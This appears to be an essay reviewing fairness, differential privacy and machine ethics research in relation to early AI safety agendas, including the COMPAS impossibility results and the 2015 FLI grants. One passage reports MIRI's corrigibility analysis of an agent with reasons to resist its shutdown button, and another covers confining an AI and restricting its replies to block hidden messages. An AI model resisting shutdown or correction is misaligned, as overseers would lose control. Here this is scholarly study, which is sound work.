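FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low-risk.
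- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labelled high-risk.

The equation holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk, because it follows from counting. For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend. The tool misses 30% of them and correctly flags the other 350. Those 350 must make up 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 150 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 30%.

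In the other group the base rate is 20%. The tool correctly flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 7.5%. A non-reoffender in the high-rate group is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, although the label is equally reliable in both groups.

If a designer lowered that group's false positive rate from 30% to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, the equation implies that its false negative rate would rise to 82.5%, so the tool would miss most of the group's reoffenders. When base rates differ, two groups with equal PPVs cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

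In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. In a rough calculation from ProPublica's counts, combining the PPV and FNR that COMPAS had for black defendants with the base rate of white defendants gives a false positive rate of about 27%, compared with the actual 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

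Chouldechova showed how the disparity could harm defendants. If a court gives a lenient penalty to low-risk defendants and a harsh one to high-risk defendants, the average extra penalty for black defendants who would not have reoffended is the gap between the two penalties times the gap in false positive rates. She also checked whether serious criminal histories explained the gap in false positive rates, and found that it persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours who had few prior offences. She wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The same gap would have a different meaning where a high score brings help instead of punishment.

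Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a more general result for scores that state a probability. They call the people who have the property in question, such as future reoffenders, *positives*, and everyone else *negatives*. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in a group who get a score of, say, 0.6, 60% are positives.
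- *Balance for the positive class*: positives have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the two groups have the same base rate or if the data permit perfect prediction. A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p, so

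p = (1 − p)x + py, and therefore (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score x among negatives and the same average score y among positives. If y is below 1, calibration makes p/(1 − p) equal to x/(1 − y) in each group, where p is the group's base rate, so the groups have the same base rate. If y is 1, then x must be 0, so prediction is perfect, with every positive scoring 1 and every negative scoring 0.

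Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a person does not avoid the problem. They took no position on which condition should be relaxed.

### The case for calling discrimination an accident

A hiring program that learns to reject women because it was trained on biased managers' past choices fits the definition of an accident. Several of these papers are about this kind of unintended harm. Chouldechova, for instance, defined disparate impact as an *unintended* disproportionate harm to a group.

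Like the hiring program, a risk score can have the wrong objective. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* explains that arrest data, especially for drug crimes, may overrepresent minorities whom the police watch more closely. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would reproduce this bias. The gap between arrests and crimes also makes the COMPAS figures harder to interpret, because ProPublica's "false positives" are people who were not arrested again, and the base rates in Chouldechova's equation are rates of arrest.

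Amodei and colleagues' account of side effects also applies to fairness. They warned that an objective covering only one aspect of the world "implicitly expresses indifference" to the others. A lender that trains a model only to minimise defaults has expressed indifference to how the errors fall across groups. For robots, Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising changes to the environment, but conceded that the result could depend heavily on how the designer measures the distance between two states of the world. Dwork and colleagues had faced a similar difficulty in measuring the distance between two people.

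The closest parallel involves supervision. Dwork and colleagues imagined an expert panel that could judge how similar two people are. Consulting the panel would be expensive, so they asked how few questions would be enough to reconstruct a usable similarity metric. About five years later, Amodei and colleagues described a problem with the same structure, "scalable oversight", in which checking with a person is too expensive to do often.

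| Problem in fairness research | Nearest accident problem | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest records stand in for crime | Wrong objective function | Nobody may have unbiased records from which to build the right objective |
| A model that minimises average error fits the majority best | Poor training data or too simple a model | Overall error may already be as low as the model allows; the complaint is about who bears it |
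| A court learns whether a prisoner reoffends only by releasing him | Safe exploration | Fairness researchers also ask which group bears the cost of experiments |
| Only costly experts can judge who is similar | Scalable oversight | The experts speak for society, and the firm may disagree with them |

### The case against

The right-hand column shows a problem with the whole comparison. Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a departure from what "a human designer had in mind". That description suits an office robot, since everyone agrees that it shouldn't break the vase. It suits COMPAS less well, because the company that built the score, the county that used it and the defendants whose freedom depended on it could each have named a different goal. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score was meant to predict a new offence within two years. By this standard the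 tool was mediocre but even-handed, ranking pairs of defendants correctly by risk about 62% of the time among both black and white defendants. ProPublica objected to something outside this stated goal.

The impossibility results raise a separate problem for classifying these harms as accidents. Harm results from poor design only if a better design would have prevented it, but when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, every design violates at least one of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. A designer who knows the theorem and chooses calibration expects unequal error rates and accepts them. The resulting harm is then not "unexpected", as the definition requires, although the defendants are no better off. The same harm could therefore count as an accident or a deliberate choice, depending on whether the designer knew the theorem.

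Dwork and colleagues went further and did not assume good intentions. They wrote that their "fundamental skepticism regarding the vendor" distinguished their work from much of the earlier literature on fairness. An appendix lists the practices they wanted to prevent, several of them deliberate, such as openly testing for membership of a group and giving its members a worse outcome, or rejecting one outstanding applicant from the majority to refute charges of bias. In Amodei and colleagues' vocabulary, a lender who uses a classifier in this way commits abuse. The Lipschitz condition restricts the classifier whatever the lender's motives, so it guards against both accidental and deliberate discrimination. Fairness research of this kind therefore falls on both sides of the distinction that Amodei and colleagues drew between accidents and related problems.

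Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, asked "whose version of fair" a system embodies. They separated the questions of whether it is fair to build a system at all, whether a fair technical method exists, and whether the results are fair. Nearly everyone accepts the objective of some tasks, such as finding tumours in scans, but the objective of others, such as predicting who will reoffend, is disputed. They gave the example of programs that infer a person's mental health from social media. Researchers had published such work with little controversy, but many users were angry when they learned that Facebook was classifying teenagers by feelings such as worthlessness. Making the program equally accurate for boys and girls would not have resolved these users' objection. Skirpan and Gorelick concluded that a system can be fair only if its makers justify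 their definition of fairness in context and give the people affected a way to object.

Their essay also weakens the contrast with safety research. They surveyed the fairness literature and found that nearly all of it dealt with technical methods and results, and hardly any with whether to build a system. They complained that engineers decided which groups to protect and what to optimise without consulting those groups. Hardt and colleagues' method, for example, offers no way to object to the outcome that a lender chooses to predict. In this respect, much of the fairness research of 2016 was as centred on the designer as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

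A defender of the accident definition can reply that it allows for "perhaps informally specified" goals. Most employers would say that they do not want to discriminate, and on this reading a biased hiring program fails to meet a goal that they never wrote down. This reply does not help when the designer is indifferent to discrimination or when people disagree about what fairness requires. The definition therefore covers the mechanisms described in much of the technical literature, but it does not determine whose objective a system ought to serve.

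### Differential privacy

Privacy research has a more settled central definition. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records and releases it. Differential privacy limits how much the released model can depend on any one patient. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used the following version. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible results,

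Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and smaller values protect privacy better. The term δ (delta) allows a small probability that the limit fails. If ε is 0.1, one patient's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, apart from δ. Someone who studies the model then learns very little about whether that patient was in the data.

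Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly, generalises differential privacy, which requires a procedure to treat similar databases similarly. Dwork had helped to found the study of differential privacy, and the fairness paper uses some algorithms from that field.

Neural networks were a hard case because they have many parameters and training uses the data thousands of times. It is hard to know how much any one record affected the finished parameters, and adding enough noise to them to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues instead added noise during training. Their method changes the usual procedure, in which a program repeatedly computes a *gradient*, the direction in which the network's errors grow fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way.

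1. The program picks a random sample of training examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C. If C is 4, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to a third of its size and one of length 3 stays as it is. No single person can then pull the model very far.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the expected size of the sample. The noise hides whether any particular person contributed.
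5. It moves the parameters a small step against this noisy average.
6. An "accountant" routine adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training stops before the total exceeds a budget fixed in advance.

The moments accountant, a method of adding up the privacy loss from each training step, was one of the main contributions of "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" (2016). For one setting with 10,000 steps, the best earlier method could guarantee only an ε of 9.34. The moments accountant gave a stronger guarantee of 1.26 for the same training run.

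They tested the training method on two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), with δ set to 1 in 100,000.

| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 90% | not reported |
| 2 | 7.4 | 95% | 67% |
| 4 | 55 | not reported | 70% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 73% |
| No privacy | no limit | 98.3% | about 80% |

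Abadi and colleagues described the loss in model quality as modest. That is fair for the digits, but less so for the photographs, where even the loosest privacy setting lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. An ε of 8 is also a weak guarantee in theory, since it allows one record to change the odds of a result by a factor of almost 3,000. This is an upper limit, however, and the actual leakage may be far smaller.

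### Leaked training data as accident or security failure

Abadi and colleagues described the threat in security terms. They assumed an adversary who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and may even control every training record except the one under attack. They cited an attack by Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered images of faces from a face recognition system. Amodei and colleagues classed attacks on a legitimate system as security problems, a category that would include the attack on the face recognition system.

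The weakness exists before any attacker exploits it. A large network can store fine details of its training examples, and a designer who trains it only for accuracy does nothing to prevent this. Private data can also leak without an attacker. For example, a phone keyboard trained on millions of private messages might suggest a stranger's home address to someone typing a letter. This would be an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense, because the designer wanted useful suggestions and got a harmful, unexpected result.

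The leak fits less neatly into their categories of causes. A wrong objective should do harm even with unlimited data, whereas each person's influence on a model tends to shrink as the dataset grows, and Abadi and colleagues' method then needs less noise to protect each person's data. The leak is not simply a bad decision from poor data either, because the keyboard may have predicted the next words correctly. Still, a leak can be an accident or a security failure, depending on how the data came out, and the same training method protects against both.

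People can lose privacy even when nobody attacks a system and it does what its designer wanted. Dwork and colleagues mentioned life insurers who were testing whether online data on food purchases and exercise could predict an applicant's risk of disease. An insurer could train such a model with strong differential privacy, so that it revealed almost nothing about the people in the training data. The model could still infer a new applicant's illness from her shopping, and differential privacy does not address whether anyone should make that inference.

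### From workshops to a conference

By February 2018 the FAT/ML workshops had grown into a full conference. Sorelle Friedler, one of the speakers in Montreal, edited the proceedings with Christo Wilson. PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) lists two keynote talks and 17 contributed papers. Amit Datta, Anupam Datta, Michael Tschantz and two co-authors returned to discrimination in online advertising. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the accuracy of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Other papers covered child protection hotlines, the right to an explanation and fair access to privacy.

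A month later, about fifty experts from universities, industry and government met in Philadelphia to assess the field. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, which summarises the meeting, describes the field's understanding of its basic questions as still in its infancy. Most work had examined a single decision by a single classifier, but researchers were beginning to study larger systems. They had found that fair components often combine into an unfair system, whereas differentially private components combine into a private one. They had also modelled feedback in predictive policing. Officers make more arrests where they patrol more, and a program that learns from those arrests sends them back to the same districts. Adding crimes that residents report to the program's data reduces the effect, but how well any correction works depends on how crime, policing and arrests are related,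 which is very hard to infer from the data.

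## Machine ethics and its relation to AI safety

Researchers in machine ethics wanted machines to make moral judgements themselves, whereas most fairness researchers left those judgements to people, who would decide which limits a program had to obey. Some machine ethics researchers published alongside the existential-risk community, so their work is an obvious addition to a corpus that looks too narrow. They usually wrote about a single robot or program facing a moral choice, and whether adding their work would help depends on how relevant that subject is.

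### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor classified robots, a term he uses to include software, by the role ethics plays in their behaviour.

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and limits daily withdrawals.
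- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents. He thought full agents might never exist, and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

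He did not think a machine needed consciousness for this, since a chess program plays well without it. He also thought it could do without an algorithm that settles every moral question, since people manage without one. He took the lack of common sense more seriously, because computers did badly in open, unpredictable surroundings. He therefore expected ethical robots to work first in limited settings, such as disaster relief. He argued that a machine might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and with less bias than the officials did.

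The COMPAS risk score is an ethical impact agent by these definitions, and a classifier that obeys Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition is an implicit ethical agent. Moor's scheme can therefore include discrimination by algorithms. But his advice steered researchers towards machines that reason about right and wrong, which even a fair lending model does not do. And in his disaster example, the machine is the remedy for people's bias.

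### Top-down and bottom-up designs

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen divided designs for moral machines into two types. In a top-down design, the designers choose an ethical theory and try to build a system that can apply it (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*). In a bottom-up design, the machine learns its ethics from experience, for instance by drawing general principles from particular cases. Wallach and Allen doubted that either would work alone and argued for a hybrid.

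Wallach had several objections to top-down designs. A utilitarian machine has to add up the consequences of each action, but its information is limited, the effects go on indefinitely, and the theory gives no rule for when to stop counting. The machine also faces the *frame problem*, which is how to pick out the relevant facts without first examining all the others. Nevertheless, Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot that judges actions by their consequences, and suggests that one based on duty or virtue ethics would be much harder to design.

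The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a working hybrid with Chris Armen. Their program MedEthEx (2006) gives advice on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good.

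1. The program asks the user about the case and turns the answers into scores. Each of the two actions gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.
2. It subtracts one action's scores from the other's, which shows how the two differ on each duty.
3. During training, it receives cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. A method called inductive logic programming then searches for a rule that fits all of them.
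4. It applies the rule to new cases.

The scoring allowed 18 possible cases. After training on four of them, the program learned a rule that gave the answers ethicists favoured in the other 14. Under this rule, the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or seriously fail to do good. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The worker should accept his decision if he refuses because of long-held religious beliefs, but should try again if he has an irrational fear of all medicines because a relative died after taking one.

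MedEthEx was given duties from medical ethics and learned how to weigh them. In later work, a program also learned the duties themselves through dialogue. That work is listed in the bibliography of *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion with the Andersons. MedEthEx shows that a machine can extract a usable principle from a few expert verdicts when the problem is small and tidy. The person answering the program's questions must still make the hardest judgement, which is how autonomous a frightened patient's decision is.

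### Machine ethics in the existential-risk community

Writers concerned with far more capable machines took an early interest in this research. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton described machine ethics as a field that "seeks to make artificial agents safer". They noted that its researchers usually imagined machines that had less autonomy than people and that people would improve step by step. They thought this assumption fitted the near future well but might not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

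Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), who worked at MIRI, made the same point with a thought experiment in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They were concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself until people cannot stop it. They asked the reader to imagine an enormously powerful genie that takes its instructions literally. The genie will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever.

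If the genie has to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If it has to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If it has to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Rules do not solve the problem, because a machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle and remove it, and a rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs exact definitions of "harm" and "humans".

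Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected learning from cases, at least for a machine that powerful. They retold a well-known story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well at first, even on photographs not used in training, but failed on a new set taken later in the same forest. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. A machine could learn the wrong lesson from moral examples in the same way, and a very powerful one would create situations unlike any in its training.

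This is a severe test, and a theory that fails it may still be good enough for a program like MedEthEx, which cannot rewire people's brains. But Muehlhauser and Helm wrote as contributors to machine ethics, not as outside critics. They wanted "a machine ethics suitable for navigating an intelligence explosion", and so presented MIRI's central problem as one for the field to solve.

Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished more firmly between work on advanced AI and work on narrower systems. Their survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, came out online on 19 December 2014, between the Montreal workshop and MIRI's agenda. In a footnote, they described "two separate communities" working on automated moral decisions, one on advanced AGI and the other on more immediate applications.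 They also stated their rule for including machine ethics papers, which is rare. They cited this work only where it seemed relevant, leaving out papers too focused on narrow systems and most of the work on military robots.

They acknowledged that AGI might compete with people for jobs, or give overwhelming power to the groups that control it, but they also narrowed the subject to systems that do unexpected harm although their owners meant well. Amodei and colleagues later defined accidents in much the same terms. Present-day systems appear in the survey mainly as illustrations, such as the automated trading that contributed to the stock market crash of May 2010, or software that wrongly flags a credit card as stolen.

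### A mortgage algorithm that discriminates by race

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft of a handbook chapter published in 2014, comes from this community and begins with a hypothetical case of discrimination. A bank uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given the applicants' race. Yet the algorithm's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

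The explanation could be that the algorithm uses addresses, and so penalises people who were born in or once lived in very poor areas. An auditor might discover this if the algorithm were a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that a person can read. With a complicated neural network, the reason might be nearly impossible to find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that when algorithms take over social tasks, people should be able to inspect them, predict them and find someone responsible when they fail, and that the algorithms should be hard to manipulate. They also warned that a bureaucrat who would be blamed for overriding a machine has a strong incentive to defer to it.

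Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described how a program can discriminate without data on race, and had remarked that this "might be transpiring even as we write". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the main source for MIRI's 2014 agenda, and Yudkowsky later co-wrote MIRI's 2016 agenda, which does not mention discrimination. This is strong evidence against a blind spot, because Yudkowsky already knew about the problem.

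The chapter also treats algorithmic discrimination as a smaller concern than human extinction. It uses the mortgage case to introduce design requirements, then moves on to AGI, the moral status of machines and superintelligence. It lists an unjustly refused mortgage as a harm "on an individual scale" and human extinction as one on a global or cosmic scale. But in its own example the approval rate for black applicants falls, which is a harm to a group. It concludes that current AI raises few ethical issues not already present in the design of cars or power plants. The draft cites none of the fairness research that had begun to appear by 2008.

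Bostrom and Yudkowsky ended with "perhaps the ultimate challenge of machine ethics", that of building a machine that becomes more ethical than its makers. In their example, if Archimedes had built a lasting mind with the morals of ancient Greece, it would have gone on approving of slavery. They wanted a method that would have worked even for him, although he could not have known which of his beliefs were wrong.

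### Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided and proposed "safety engineering" for intelligent systems instead.

Yampolskiy complained that most papers on machine ethics were purely philosophical debates about whether to give machines Kantian, utilitarian or some other morals. He argued that no ethical code could satisfy all of humanity, because ethical norms are not universal, and that even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would do some immoral things, because people do. He therefore wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", regardless of any moral views they might have.

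Yampolskiy's main example was confinement, which means sealing off a powerful system and restricting what it can communicate. Its operators would ask only "safe questions", which a person could have answered unaided. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of testing, and asks the machine which to try first. The answer can save three years at most, a lucky guess could have saved as much, and a one-word reply leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy proposed, as the field's grand challenge, developing safety mechanisms for systems that redesign themselves, ideally with each generation supplying a proof that it is safe.

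His paper takes a more moderate position than its subtitle suggests. He asked that scientific work on safety *supplement* the philosophical discussion, and he wanted the experts who vet questions for safety to know the latest work in machine ethics.

In an interview that MIRI published, he used military drones to explain the difference. A fully autonomous drone has to decide which people are enemies worth killing, while a drone that only locates possible targets leaves that decision to a person. He argued that people who gave machines such decisions could never take the power back and would have no way to punish a machine that judged badly.

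Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, replied that the two approaches complement each other. Engineering constraints might be enough for the limited systems of the time, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would also need goals that match what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that constraints would not control such a machine, but thought that nothing else would either. He argued that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that nobody could verify that a self-improving system still followed them. The system might discard its concern for people as a bias, much as some religious believers lose their faith. Muehlhauser answered that some kinds of machine would judge what is rational by their goals, and so would have no reason to judge those goals irrational. When he asked whether this left no winning option, Yampolskiy said yes, and that engineering would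 at best delay the problem.

The argument has other weaknesses. Yampolskiy argued against building full ethical agents, but Moor had advised aiming for explicit ones instead. The point about rival moral codes does apply to explicit agents, but laws also differ between countries, so requiring machines to be "law abiding" does not remove the disagreement.

The drone example is also weaker than it looks, because a person who always follows the machine's advice makes the decision only in name. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that people supervising some missile defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also discussed APACHE, a program that advises doctors, whose recommendations might become so routine that doctors would find them hard to challenge.

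Safety engineering also involves ethical choices. Yampolskiy compared it with product design, where the test is whether a system strictly follows its formal specification, but someone has to write that specification. The bank's mortgage program may have done exactly what its specification required, which was to predict who would repay. Replacing machine ethics with safety engineering would have helped the rejected applicants only if the engineers had first decided that equal treatment was part of safety.

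### Machine ethics and value learning

MIRI's preferred alternative was *value learning*, in which a system works out what people want from evidence such as their choices. Soares wrote about it in one of the agenda's six supporting papers, and Sotala and Yampolskiy rated it among the most promising approaches for the long term.

| | Top-down machine ethics | Learning from moral cases | Value learning |
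|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | A moral theory or set of rules | Experts' verdicts on sample cases | People's choices, as evidence of their values |
| Must specify | Every term in the theory, and what to do when rules conflict | Which features of a case matter, and whose verdicts count | How choices relate to values, and whose values count |
| Typical failure | Literal obedience with results that nobody wanted | A wrong principle that happens to fit the examples | Mistaking people's errors and habits for their values |

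The difficulty with the last column is that people do not always choose what they value, or even know what it is. Muehlhauser and Helm described an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand and asked the men to explain their choice. Few noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

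A machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour therefore needs a model of their mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm cited a 2004 method by Nielsen and Jensen, which treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true preferences. This works if the errors are random. But if a woman wants to stop eating cake and still eats it nine days out of ten, the method would conclude that she wants the cake and slips up when she refuses it. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested using neuroscience to separate deliberate choices from habitual ones, and giving weight only to the deliberate ones.

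They also wanted to go beyond people's current values to *extrapolated* ones, which people would hold if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. They admitted they did not know whose values to extrapolate, by what procedure, or how far different people's values would converge. Their own objection to learning from cases applies here too, because a machine can learn the wrong lesson from choices as well as from verdicts.

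Discrimination is a difficult case for all three approaches. A top-down designer has to define it, and so faces the conflict between fairness measures that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. A machine that learns from biased experts will adopt their bias. A value learner that watches managers reject women may conclude that the managers value all-male teams, which some of them do. Extrapolating a manager's values might correct a prejudice he would be ashamed of, but not one he would endorse on reflection. The outcome then depends on whose values count, a question Skirpan and Gorelick also raised when they asked whose version of fairness a system embodies.

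### The AAAI workshop of January 2015

The two communities met in Austin on 25 January 2015, six weeks after the first FAT/ML workshop. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists the 14 papers of the workshop, which fall into these groups by title:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Goals and control of advanced agents (5) | "Corrigibility"; "Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents"; "Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption"; "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI"; "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" |
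| Moral conduct of machines (6) | "Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems"; "Dealing with Ethical Conflicts in Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems"; "Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts"; "Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour"; "Is It Morally Acceptable for a System to Lie to Persuade Me?"; "On Keeping Secrets" |
| Work and education (1) | "Economic Possibilities for Our Children" |
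| Teaching (1) | "Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction" |
| Unclear (1) | "When Robots Play Dice" |

More than a third of the papers were therefore about safety in MIRI's sense. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is another of the six papers supporting MIRI's agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though a rational agent has reasons to resist. An agent that cares only about its task has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, but if its designers make shutdown too attractive, it has a reason to press the button itself. A corrigible agent must also pass the right behaviour on to any subsystem it creates. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues analysed met all these requirements.

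*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015), and *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) appeared in the same volume. A decade earlier, Hibbard had submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) to an AAAI symposium on machine ethics. In it, Hibbard warned that such machines could reverse a long trend towards social equality, and called for a political movement to regulate their motives. Contact between the two fields continued after 2015. The Future of Life Institute helped to fund a July 2016 workshop, held just before a large AI conference and described on the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* page.

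None of the workshop's 14 paper titles mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. One paper concerns the future of work, which Russell and colleagues had already covered at length. "On Keeping Secrets" is about the ethics of hiding information and is at most loosely related to privacy research. A paper can discuss discrimination without naming it in its title, so the titles indicate only the workshop's main subjects. On that evidence, adding the workshop to the four agendas would do little to answer the charge that the agendas neglected bias.

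There is also reason to expect the same of machine ethics more widely, because researchers like the Andersons judged one decision at a time, and discrimination often shows only across many. Suppose nurses using MedEthEx tend to rate refusals by immigrant patients as less autonomous. The program will then advise them to challenge immigrants' refusals more often. Each piece of advice will follow the rule, and no single case will look wrong. Someone would have to compare groups of patients to find the pattern, as ProPublica compared groups of defendants.

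Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example makes such a comparison, and their chapter would be included in a corpus that covered machine ethics. But it would also be included in a corpus limited to the existential-risk community, because both of them belonged to that community.

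## Rules for deciding which works count

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter is easier to place than most writings of the period, whose status depends on the inclusion rule. A critic could count works whose authors called them AI safety, works by people with a certain employer, funder or venue, or works that fit a stated definition. A critic could also judge works by whether the agendas cited them, how severe the harm is, or whether they fit a definition in use today. All six rules have some merit, but they give different results for well-known works, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the works' content.

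### The authors' own label

Under the first rule, a work counts if its authors called it AI safety. Anyone can apply this rule with a keyword search, and it follows the authors' own view of their work.

Few people used the phrase "AI safety" consistently. Of the four agendas, only "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has it in the title. The open letter of January 2015, which recommended the research priorities of Russell and colleagues, calls for "robust and beneficial" AI and never uses the phrase. "Concrete Problems" nevertheless lists the letter under "Other Calls for Work on Safety". When Elon Musk promised $10 million for research, he summed up the letter as leading researchers saying "that AI safety is important".

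The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and ran Musk's grant programme, changed its wording within months. In its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), released on 22 January 2015 according to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016), the institute again asked for research on robust and beneficial AI and did not mention AI safety. By August, in its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), it was announcing "37 AI safety research teams", and its website now lists the awards as the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. One of the 37 projects was a study of tax policy in an automated economy, which the institute began to call AI safety research after the author had applied, although the project had not changed.

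### Employer, funder or venue

A critic who accuses a community is accusing its people, so it makes sense to choose works by who was behind them. The critic lists the existential-risk community's institutions and counts whatever their staff wrote, their donors funded or their workshops accepted. The critic can then find relevant work whatever terms it uses. The rule is harder to apply when a work's employer, funder and venue don't all belong to that community.

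"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, all of them outsiders by employer, since none listed MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. But three of them had ties to the community's funders. Paul Christiano acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The same grant programme had awarded Jacob Steinhardt $88,050 for a summer school for gifted teenagers, and Dario Amodei had helped its second donor, Open Philanthropy, review the first round of applications.

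The 2015 grants are good evidence of what those funders considered within their scope. In its call, the institute warned that the creation of superhuman AI might be the last event in human history, and it gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Yet it accepted any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial, even on a topic it had not named. Its examples included liability for autonomous systems, a ban on some weapons, labour market forecasts, and privacy from AI that interprets phone calls and shopping habits.

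Nearly 300 people applied. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that. The grants are grouped below by the main subject of their published summaries.

| Subject | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work on reliable or aligned systems | 20 | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour; proving that software is correct |
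| Machines that follow moral principles | 3 | A system that weighs rights, roles and promises as well as consequences |
| Forecasting, strategy and policy | 5 | An Oxford-Cambridge research centre led by Bostrom |
| Economics | 3 | Tax policy under automation; trading programs and financial crises; a meeting on the future of work |
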